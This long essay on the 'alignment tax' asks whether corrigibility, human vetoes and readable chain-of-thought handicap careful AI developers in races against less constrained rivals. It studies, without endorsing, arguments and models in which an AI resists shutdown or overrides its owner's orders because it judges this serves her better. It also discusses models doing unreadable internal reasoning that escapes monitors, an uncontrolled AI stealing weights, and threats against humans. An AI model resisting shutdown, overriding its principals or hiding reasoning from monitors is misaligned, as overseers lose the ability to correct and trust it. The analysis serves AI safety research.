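
Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, argued in a debate with Paul Christiano that the handicap grows. People make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist pursuing their real goals, and a corrigible AI goes along with those mistakes because its owner has the last word. It will therefore do worse than an AI that understands the owner's goals and pursues them with all its ability, and much worse if uncontrolled AIs are around to exploit the owner's errors. Dai concluded that corrigibility and long-run success are fundamentally in tension.

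Suppose an owner tells her AI to keep her money in cash for a year. The AI warns her that it expects a rival to buy up the best chip factories in the meantime, but she doesn't follow the argument and repeats the order. A corrigible AI keeps the money in cash. As its forecasts improve, she loses more by giving such orders.

Christiano answered that an AI can respect its owner's wishes without following her poor business advice. By wishes he meant what she would prefer if she thought it through, which is to gain influence she can use later and to keep control of it. An AI can use all its skill to serve that preference. This reduces the handicap by letting the AI defer less to what she says, but that also weakens her control. The AI might decide that on reflection she would want it to keep running, and resist when she tries to shut it down, which is when deference matters most.

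*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model that helps separate the cases in which deference helps from those in which it hurts. In the model, a machine can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is good for the person, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her.

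If the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting at once. Suppose the machine assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth +10 to her and 40% to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the action whenever it is bad, so correctability makes this machine three times as useful.

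People do make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which would be irresponsible if it offered the toddler a big red off switch. They model human error with a formula in which the person allows an action worth U with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

The larger β is, the more often she errs. With β = 10, she allows a good action worth 10 about 73% of the time and a bad one worth −10 about 27% of the time. The table applies these figures to machines that are increasingly, and justifiably, certain.

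| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain or loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 3.3 | +1.3 |
| 73% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 6.3 | −1.7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 7.2 | −2.6 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 7.3 | −2.7 |

Deferring to a person helps as long as the machine's judgement is worse than the person's, and becomes a handicap once it is better. The handicap then grows with the machine's ability, which supports Dai, but it levels off because the person's error rate limits how much can be lost by deferring. Once a machine is 99% reliable, further improvement adds almost nothing to the handicap.

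That limit depends on the kind of decision. The formula assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake. If a good action were worth 50, the person would approve it 99.3% of the time, and waiting would lose only 0.3. That may be true of choices she understands. If she can't follow a superintelligence's plan, she may be as unreliable about a vital matter as about a trivial one. If she had the same 73% chance of allowing an action worth 50, waiting would lose 13.4.

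The model also shows why a more capable machine might stop deferring of its own accord. It defers because the person may know something about her wishes that it doesn't, and this reason weakens as the machine learns. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about what she wants. A designer could keep the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value it produces, more sharply when it has more actions to choose from. At the extreme, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the machine asks permission so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

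### What an obedient machine gives up

The off-switch game has a single decision, while *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a long series of orders. One robot always obeys. Another uses the orders to infer what the person wants, then does what would serve her preferences best. Milli and her colleagues call the extra value that the second robot produces its "autonomy advantage". They prove that the best possible robot of this kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two are equal only if the person always gives the best order.

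The robot's advantage over an obedient one is eventually larger when people give worse orders, but it takes longer to appear because those orders are weaker evidence of what they want. In the long run the robot follows an order only when the order is right. So, as in the off-switch game, the loss from obedience depends on the gap between the person's judgement and the machine's, and the person's mistakes limit how large that loss can be.

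These proofs assume that the robot has a correct picture of what people can want. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which it didn't. When the robot's model left out things that the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. For example, if the model includes speed and price but not noise, and the owner keeps choosing a slow, quiet machine, the robot treats her choices as mistakes. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient than necessary but still did better than the one that simply followed orders.

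They also tried a remedy in which the robot obeyed the first ten orders unconditionally and checked whether its model could explain them. If it couldn't, the robot kept obeying. This helped when the model was missing features and did little harm otherwise. They advised eventually aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, and erring on the side of obedience until then.

This means that a careless developer doesn't gain the full advantage of autonomy by dropping obedience. Its system will sometimes be confidently wrong about what its owner wants, and the owner will have no way to correct it. Such errors are less of a handicap in a struggle for power, because money, territory and computing power are easy to measure, and a system can pursue them well while missing most of what people care about. Neglecting those things harms people without slowing the system down. An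 AI acting outside human control has no owner whose wishes it could misread, so this handicap doesn't apply to it.

A careful actor can also limit the loss by deferring to people less often. If the machine in the table is always right and people decide only one case in a hundred, the average loss falls from 2.7 to 0.027. A rarely used right to stop the machine therefore causes a much smaller loss than a duty to ask every time. This approach works only if people can tell which cases to decide, which gets harder as the machine's plans get harder to understand.

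### The price of readable reasoning

Overseers can check the written steps of reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a monitor that reads these steps usually detects misbehaviour far better than one that sees only the model's actions and answers. Models that reason for longer also tend to be easier to monitor.

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can take place in internal activity that nobody can read. To test whether this matters, OpenAI trained a family of models with pre-training budgets that differed by a factor of a hundred, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that thinks for longer could match a larger one that thinks briefly, and was easier to monitor. But it needed more computation to do so, and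 developers might also have to accept slightly lower ability, a trade-off OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax".

The handicap from requiring written reasoning could grow as models improve. Suppose one model needs 1,000 tokens of written reasoning to solve a problem, and its successor could solve it with 100 tokens and more internal computation. If every token takes equal computation, a developer that still requires the full written reasoning uses about ten times as much computation as a rival that doesn't. The gap would widen again if the next model needed no written reasoning at all. Dropping the requirement would also save time, which OpenAI left out of its comparison.

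So far there is little sign that this has happened. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability, though OpenAI doesn't rule out that much larger runs would. Its study of model size is also small, since OpenAI trained each model once and tested abilities only in mathematics, science and programming.

Other options use less computation. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its actions, and reading the reasoning behind its replies, improved monitoring further. Developers can do this afterwards and only where they are suspicious. They could also reserve the slower, more readable model for dangerous tasks. By Leike's conversion, using ten times the computation on 1% of tasks adds only 9% to the total. But if a model can do its dangerous thinking without writing it down, generating more text may not reveal it.

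### Once-and-done problems and ongoing ones

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) proposes a curve showing how much investment in safety a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability, compared with the total investment in making it capable. The curve can rise at some levels and fall at others.

He distinguishes two kinds of problem. A once-and-done problem has a clean solution that takes little effort to apply from then on. Error-correcting codes solved noisy signals this way, and fire-resistant materials allow much larger buildings than the materials' inventors imagined. An ongoing problem keeps changing with the technology, as computer security does when each new system opens new ways to attack it. Most real problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes still use a little capacity every time, and individual security holes often have a permanent fix.

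Teaching a model to refuse requests for weapons looks close to a one-time task, and Young's falling curve fits it well. Deferring to human judgement is an ongoing handicap, since its size depends on how far the model's abilities exceed the person's. The handicap from keeping a model's reasoning readable could follow either pattern.

Cotton-Barratt expects the total safety work required to rise and then fall as a technology becomes more powerful. A powerless technology needs hardly any. Once a technology is fully mature, no safety research is left to do, and the only remaining work is applying known measures. The peak is probably in between, when developers must do safety research as well as apply its results. He allows that there could be several peaks, or none higher than the final level.

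How the share of resources needed for safety changes as capabilities grow matters as much as where it ends up. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of its peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to meet this need, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the share settles. Coordination should be fairly easy if safety never needs more than 0.1% of the resources that go to capabilities, but it will be very hard if safety needs a thousand times as much as capabilities get, even briefly.

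Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the handicap to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. He reasons that systems about as smart as humans have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, and developers would be watching for systems that tried to steer them from within. By the time of strong superintelligence, moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of aligning smarter ones. Some kinds of mind should then be safe by construction and need little oversight.

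The middle is dangerous mainly because AI may automate some kinds of research long before others. If it speeds up capability research much more than safety research, the required safety tax jumps. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research will probably be easier to automate early because it has better measures of success, though he admits the reverse is possible. The experiment by Chen and colleagues fits his view, since their agents did well on safety faults that had benchmarks. The same kind of agent could presumably improve any other score a computer can check.

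Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about this and says he would rather be wrong than vague. Will Aldred objected that safe behaviour may require good philosophical judgement, and that training improves AI most where answers are clearly right or wrong. He saw only a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence with aligned intentions would have enough of this judgement by default. Cotton-Barratt replied that his argument needs only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet test. If that skill also arrives late, so will the fall in the handicap that his curve shows.

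The predicted fall in the tax is also difficult to apply to control. Cotton-Barratt's tax is the burden of avoiding catastrophe, and he expects it to fall partly because safe minds won't need much watching. People who accept that will be relying on trust instead of control. If they insist on keeping the power to overrule a system they have every reason to trust, their own mistakes will keep making outcomes worse, as in the off-switch game. Whether human control would handicap a mature superintelligence therefore depends partly on how much control people still want.

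### Measurements that could tell the curves apart

Young proposes a test for trained behaviours. Researchers would measure how much each ability overlaps with the safety direction in a family of models of different widths, then plot the overlap against width. If the overlap for an ability keeps falling, it is accidental and increasing model size will fix it. If it levels off, it comes from the subject matter, and the developer has to accept the loss or change what it means by safety.

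Researchers would need to check the total tax rate separately. With the figures in the earlier example, it should be 0.065 at a width of 20,000. If it stayed at 0.14, each overlap could be fixed, or each could be shrinking while the model gains abilities as fast as it widens. Researchers would also have to show that these overlaps predict real losses on tests after safety training. Young's theory assumes that they do for small changes.

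To measure the effect of deference, developers could run a different experiment, testing the same agent with and without a human veto and recording how often the vetoes prove justified. In the worked case, the veto starts to do more harm than good once the machine is right more often than the person. If the share of justified vetoes falls from one generation of models to the next, deference is becoming a greater handicap. That share will be hard to judge for decisions whose results take years to appear, and a few justified vetoes could outweigh the harm from all the others if they prevent a disaster.

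A useful measure of the handicap from keeping reasoning readable is the extra computation a model needs to stay as easy to monitor as its predecessor at the same level of ability. One set of these comparisons covers OpenAI's family of models. Repeating them on each new generation would show whether the handicap is stable or growing.

All of these measurements have to hold risk constant. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point by drawing a separate curve for each level of risk people will accept. He expects the curves for AI to be far apart because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

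Even good measurements may come too early to settle the question. If he is right about where the peak lies, the total will still be rising when systems first overtake people, and measurements taken then won't show whether it will later fall.

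## How large must the handicap be before the careful actor falls behind?

A careful actor that starts with a lead can tolerate some handicap, because the rival first has to close the gap. How much it can tolerate depends mostly on whether being ahead also makes an actor faster.

### A race at a steady pace

Suppose two developers improve their models at the same constant pace, and the careful one is *L* months ahead. It then adopts safety measures that take away a share *s* of its speed. Each month the rival makes one month of progress and the careful developer makes 1 − *s*, so the lead shrinks by *s*, and

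time until the rival catches up = L ÷ s

If the careful actor has a seven-month lead, about what ChinaTalk estimates for the United States over China, and a 20% handicap, its rival catches up after 35 months.

A follower usually learns from the leader, for example by training on its models' answers or hiring its staff. When the leader slows down, the follower has less to learn from and slows down too. Call *c* the share of the slowdown that passes to the follower. If the leader loses 20% of its speed and *c* is one half, the follower loses 10%, and

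time until the rival catches up = L ÷ (s × (1 − c))

That is 70 months in this example. The table gives the time for other handicaps, always with a seven-month lead.

| Speed the leader gives up | Rival keeps its full pace | Rival slows half as much as the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 months | 280 months |
| 10% | 70 months | 140 months |
| 20% | 35 months | 70 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 28 months |

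Whether 35 months is long enough depends on how far away the prize is. Suppose the first developer to reach some level of ability wins, and the leader is *F* months of progress away from it. The leader arrives after F ÷ (1 − s) months and the rival after F + L months, so the leader wins if

s < L ÷ (F + L)

With a seven-month lead, the largest handicap the careful actor can carry without falling behind is 37% if superintelligence is a year away, 23% if it is two years away and 10% if it is five years away. An actor with a 20% handicap would therefore win the two-year race by a month and lose the five-year race by eight. People who think superintelligence is close have less reason to worry about this kind of handicap, but more reason to worry about finishing the safety work in time.

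The rival also has to survive until it catches up. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a race model in which careful players give up some payoff and move more slowly, while careless players bear the risk of disaster themselves. If a careless rival had a 2% chance each month of ruining itself, it would have a 49% chance of lasting 35 months and a 24% chance of lasting 70. But this helps the careful actor only if the accident hurts nobody else, and a rival that lost control of a superintelligence would probably harm others too.

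### When progress feeds on itself

AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems. A developer that is ahead has better research assistants, so its lead may also make it faster. Suppose that each developer's pace doubles with every 12 months of progress it makes, measuring a month of progress by what the rival achieves in a month today. A developer seven months ahead is then 2^(7/12), or about 1.5, times as fast as its rival. If it gives up a share *s* of its speed, it is still faster as long as

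s < 1 − 2^(−L/12)

A leader with a seven-month lead falls behind if its handicap exceeds 33%. With a handicap of 20%, it is still about 1.2 times as fast as its rival, so its lead grows, which speeds it up further and makes the handicap nearly harmless. With a handicap of 50%, it moves at only three-quarters of the rival's pace. Its lead shrinks, which slows it further relative to the rival, and the rival catches up in about 11.5 months instead of the 14 it would need at a steady pace.

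| Lead | Largest handicap that keeps the leader ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% |
| 3 months | 16% |
| 7 months | 33% |
| 12 months | 50% |
| 36 months | 88% |

The last row matters for an AI acting outside human control. If it starts three years behind the careful developers, feedback keeps them ahead even when their safety measures handicap them severely. But stealing the weights of a leading model would cut that lead to almost nothing, leaving a shortage of computing power as the AI's only disadvantage.

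The largest handicap a lead can offset depends on how strongly progress speeds up further progress. If pace doubles with every 24 months of progress instead of every 12, a seven-month lead can offset a handicap of only 18%. The 12-month rule can hold for only part of the race, because taken literally it gives the rival an infinite pace within 18 months. Once a shortage of, say, computing power caps both developers' pace, the lead no longer makes the leader faster, and any handicap starts to shrink the lead again.

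### Safety measures that weaken the feedback

The 33% limit assumes that the handicap slows the careful actor by the same proportion throughout. That is roughly true for a classifier that uses some extra computation, but false for a rule that limits how much of its own research a developer may hand to AI.

Suppose the careful leader insists on human approval for many research steps, so that its pace doubles only with every 24 months of progress, while its rival's doubles with every 12. At the start the leader is 1.22 times as fast as the rival, instead of 1.5 times. This 18% loss of speed looks safely below the limit, and over the first six months the leader's lead grows from seven months to almost eight. But the loss of speed also grows, reaching 50% after about 11 months, and the rival overtakes the leader after about 15 months.

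Anyone who measured this handicap at the start would have concluded that the leader could easily stay ahead despite it. Requiring humans to review a fixed share of the work has the same effect, but safeguards that apply only to released products don't.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, people mostly had to guess whether feedback already affects the race. That month METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of eleven weeks inside the company. The assessment rests on internal test scores, data on computing power and about fifteen interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact whatever it chose, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

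Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's published view that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

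That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR raises the possibility that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

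METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up today, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Other causes probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. A new technique can cause a similar speed-up, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributed an earlier one, visible in three of its four measures, to reasoning models.

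Outsiders can't check the 80% because the reasons for it are redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In terms of the catch-up formula, he was trying to protect the company's lead from copying.

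### From less research labour to less speed

A safety rule that halves the work a developer gets from its AI agents doesn't halve the developer's pace. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, while estimating how much AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and didn't see the redacted evidence.

A model's ability grows with training compute and with better algorithms. Since only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because good ideas get harder to find, and stresses that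 the figure is very uncertain.

Anthropic staff reported something similar in informal polls and interviews. Those using the most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People are poor judges of their own productivity, though. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had estimated more cautiously, based on the amount of code staff produced, that coding agents alone had sped up individual researchers more than twofold.

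Cotra's reasoning also works in reverse. Suppose that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and that AI has made algorithms improve three times as fast. The overall pace is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If a developer makes its agents wait for approval so often that it gets half as much research labour, its algorithms improve only 3 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.1 times as fast as they used to, and its overall pace falls to 1.56, a handicap of 22%. If both kept a steady pace, a rival seven months behind would need about 32 months to catch up. If the developer banned AI from its research, it would lose half its speed, and the rival would catch up in 14 months.

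This calculation gives only the initial handicap, because it ignores how lost research delays the next model. How fast the handicap would then grow depends on whether this feedback sustains itself. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the loop in stages: better models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and research effort produces better models.

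METR's findings persuaded him that the loop's link from better models to more labour is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind less about whether labour can raise the total effort. A doubling of pace without faster growth in compute contradicts the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. He found only slight evidence that research effort yields better models more easily than he had believed. His verdict on whether progress will keep accelerating is "Still could go either way."

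METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view. Its data show the pace of progress increasing once, about a year before the report. That fits the rule that pace doubles with every 12 months of progress, but it also fits a pace that doubled once and will stay at the new level.

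The handicap from control looks more like the example in which the rival overtakes after 15 months than the one with a 33% limit. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with a few signs that fully autonomous work will soon contribute more. If the next speed-up comes from letting agents work alone, a developer that insists on supervising them would miss much of it, while a rival that doesn't would get all of it.

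The duties also fall due just as AI speeds up development. Anthropic has committed to monitoring all of its internal AI development and making its models harder to steal by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in mid-July. Each new model also arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to check it before it helps build the next.

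### Racing for a single prize

So far we have assumed that the careful actor chooses its safety measures once and keeps to them. Real competitors adjust to one another, and a careful actor that sees a rival gaining may drop its constraints before it falls behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care whose AI works, and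 if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a chance of 1 ÷ *n* of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs ε ÷ *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

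s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The result changes when teams know more, and the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive for each case give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
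| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when μ is larger, meaning that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. In most cases, extra teams make it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that it also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has less room for caution.

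In the model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader ahead of the second team by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.6, because the second team has less to gain by risking disaster to overtake.

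### When better safety technology backfires

Better safety technology may not make such a race safer, because competitors can use the improvement to move faster. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this, but a small change to their model can show it. In the earlier case of two teams with full enmity, μ = 1 and no information, the risk is 50%. Someone then invents a technique that removes 30% of whatever risk remains, however careful the team is.

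If the teams were as careful as before, the risk would fall to 35%. But each unit of speed they give up now adds only 0.7 times as much safety as it did, so they have less reason to be careful. They settle where s = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, having abandoned nearly all their other precautions, and the risk rises to 65%. In this race, the teams are better off with the technique only if it removes more than half of the risk.

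A technique that reduces how much caution slows a team has the opposite effect. If teams could get the same safety for half the lost speed, they would choose full safety, and the risk would fall to zero. The effect of a new safety method on a race therefore depends on whether it reduces the alignment tax or protects teams that take no precautions. Automatic filters that work equally well on a reckless developer's model are closer to the second kind. These exact numbers depend on teams having nothing to trade except speed and safety. A law that forbade teams to drop their old precautions would preserve the full benefit of a new method.

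### When everyone can stop

In Armstrong's model, each team makes one choice and then the race is over, but in practice developers can watch each other and stop at any time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, the leading technology may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

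Suppose a firm could raise its profits by 3% with one more month of development while its rival paused, at a 1% risk of disaster. The firm continues, whatever the rival does. Later the gain falls to 1% and the risk rises to 2%. The firm would now like to stop, but only if the rival stops too.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if each firm immediately sees when the other stops and both know that both are rational, neither goes past the point where the gain equals the risk. A firm that stops there knows the other will see it and stop as well, so the careful actor can stop first without falling behind. This doesn't make the race safe, since the more advanced firm still goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

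The result depends on how quickly each firm can see that the other has stopped and how much it trusts the other. If detection is too slow, both firms can end up racing until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, which is close to what people mean by a less constrained rival. If trust is low, the race always ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational, while if trust is high, they very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm then prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

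More information makes Armstrong's race more dangerous because teams learn how strong a rival is and can respond only by cutting safety. It usually makes this race safer because firms learn that a rival has stopped and can stop in return. A treaty that let each side inspect whether the other had halted its training runs would therefore be more useful than a treaty to publish their benchmark scores.

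People who favour racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly reconciles the two positions. While the risk is low, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Once the risk is high enough, both sides do best if they stop together, but it is difficult for each to be sure that the other will stop.

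### Markets with more than one winner

In Armstrong's model a team that is slightly slower gets nothing of its own. Ordinary markets are kinder. Fudenberg and Koh's main example divides a prize between firms by a rule from the economics of contests. In one simple version, a firm with a product of quality *a*, competing with one of quality *b*, gets the share

aᵏ ÷ (aᵏ + bᵏ)

where *k* is how strongly customers react to a difference in quality. The table shows the share left to a careful firm whose safety measures make its product 10% or 30% worse.

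| Reaction to quality (k) | Share if 10% worse | Share if 30% worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 41% |
| 5 | 37% | 14% |
| 20 | 11% | less than 0.1% |

When *k* is very large, the market becomes a winner-takes-all race. Leike's view that a 10% tax might be prohibitive implies a large *k*. The models on sale in November 2026 suggest a smaller one. Mowshowitz lists scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored 12% below the best model, and OpenAI still had plenty of customers. But an index score isn't the same as quality as customers judge it, and suppliers also differ in price and in what their models do well.

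A careful firm's market share can shrink over time even if its handicap stays the same, because revenue pays for the next model. Suppose customers' sensitivity to quality is k = 5, and doubling research spending makes a model about 7% better. A firm with a 10% handicap starts with 37% of the market. It earns less than its rival, so its next model falls further behind than its safety measures alone would put it. Its share falls by less each time and settles at about 26%. If doubling research spending made the model 15% better instead, the firm would eventually lose the whole market.

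Investors can interrupt this process by funding research in the expectation of future sales, and governments can do so with subsidies or defence contracts. A developer with rich backers may therefore survive a handicap that would drive out a firm that depends on its revenue. Firms can also specialise in markets such as hospitals or banking, where customers may be paying partly for careful checking. The checking is then a handicap only in the markets the firm has chosen not to enter.

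## Can a careful majority hold off a less constrained rival?

The usual models of races and markets assume competitors of roughly similar size. But an uncontrolled AI might start with very little, in a world where careful people and their AI systems hold nearly all the money, land and computing power. The most serious reply to the competition argument is that this majority can do whatever the rival can do to gain influence, and with far more resources.

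### Why a majority can keep its share

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a simple case of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares always add up to 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on something nobody knows yet, such as which energy technology will turn out best. The game is symmetric if players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

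Suppose there are 99 careful players and one rival. The rival bets on nuclear fusion with 70% probability and on solar power with 30%. Each careful player uses the same probabilities but makes its own random draw. All 100 players are now in the same position, so they expect equal shares. The shares add up to 100%, so each player expects 1%, and the careful players together expect 99%.

This holds whichever technology turns out best. The careful players don't need to know why the rival prefers fusion. If the rival is simply a better forecaster, they benefit from its forecast by copying its odds.

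When the rival is a group, the majority divides itself into groups of the same size and each group copies the rival. If the rival holds a fraction *r* of the players, and *k* is the largest whole number no greater than 1/*r*, the majority can secure

expected share ≥ (k − 1) ÷ k

Against a rival with 1% of the players, k is 100 and the majority is guaranteed 99%. Against a rival with 40%, k is only 2, so the majority is guaranteed 50% even though it has 60% of the players.

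A small game shows that the majority can lose this much. Five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays £1, which the smaller group divides equally. Two players work together and choose different colours. The other three lose £3 between them if they all choose the same colour, and 50p if they split two and one. If each player starts with £1, the 50p loss leaves the three with £2.50 of the £5, or half. Two of them could copy the pair by choosing different colours, but the third would have no partner. With a rival as small as 1 or 2%, an unmatched remainder like this hardly matters.

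The guarantee holds only for majorities. In another of Taylor's games, the players who pick the most popular of, say, 1,000 options share the whole prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random option, leaving an outsider one chance in 1,000 of guessing it. Careful actors who held only 40% of the world's resources would therefore have no general protection. A small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes a large group's secrets hard to keep, but the copying strategy doesn't require either group to keep secrets from the other.

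Copying does require the majority to know the rival's strategy. In real life, a good action also depends on the actor's circumstances. If a rival gets rich by buying the port next to its factory, nobody else can buy that port. The majority would have to copy the rival's general method for turning circumstances into a plan, and Taylor thought it wasn't obvious how to work that out.

### Strategy-stealing and its exceptions

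Paul Christiano turned this result into a claim about AI. His strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

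The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In certain symmetric games, the first player could use any winning plan available to the second, so the second player can't have one. Christiano imagines a careful AI searching for good strategies in the same way as its rival and finding equally good ones, without having to watch the rival and imitate it. His critics pointed out that a slow gunfighter gains nothing by copying an opponent whose strategy is to shoot first, but that objection assumes the AI copies its rival afterwards.

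The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. An AI that runs a company to pay for paperclips can run it in exactly the same way as an AI that runs one for its owner, until the profits arrive. But Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail.

He thought the most important was a failure of alignment. If every highly capable AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. The alignment tax is a milder form of the same problem, since the majority can then copy the rival's strategy only with a handicap. How much this matters depends on how fast everyone's resources grow. If a safety measure slows the majority's growth by a share *s*, a rival that starts with 1% draws level after

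log₂(99) ÷ s

doublings of its own resources. A 20% handicap gives it 33 doublings, and a 50% handicap gives it 13. At the world economy's recent growth of about 3% a year, 33 doublings would take nearly 800 years. If AI made resources double every year, they would take 33 years.

Three of the failures come from changes in what people want. Later generations may not share the values of earlier ones, which Christiano considered the main way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. He worried about this much less than about AI, partly because he saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, making the handover to a new generation optional. Institutions may also drift towards other goals, such as short-term measures of success. And some values may be easier to spread. If it is easier to persuade people to adopt a crude ideology than a subtle one, people with subtle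 values can't copy that strategy.

A less constrained rival could also exploit two human weaknesses. People need food, air and a tolerable climate, so an AI that wants only paperclips could threaten them with a plague. And if an AI serves whatever its owner wants, a rival can defeat it by changing the owner's mind. Christiano thought people could defend themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but might not be willing to live that way.

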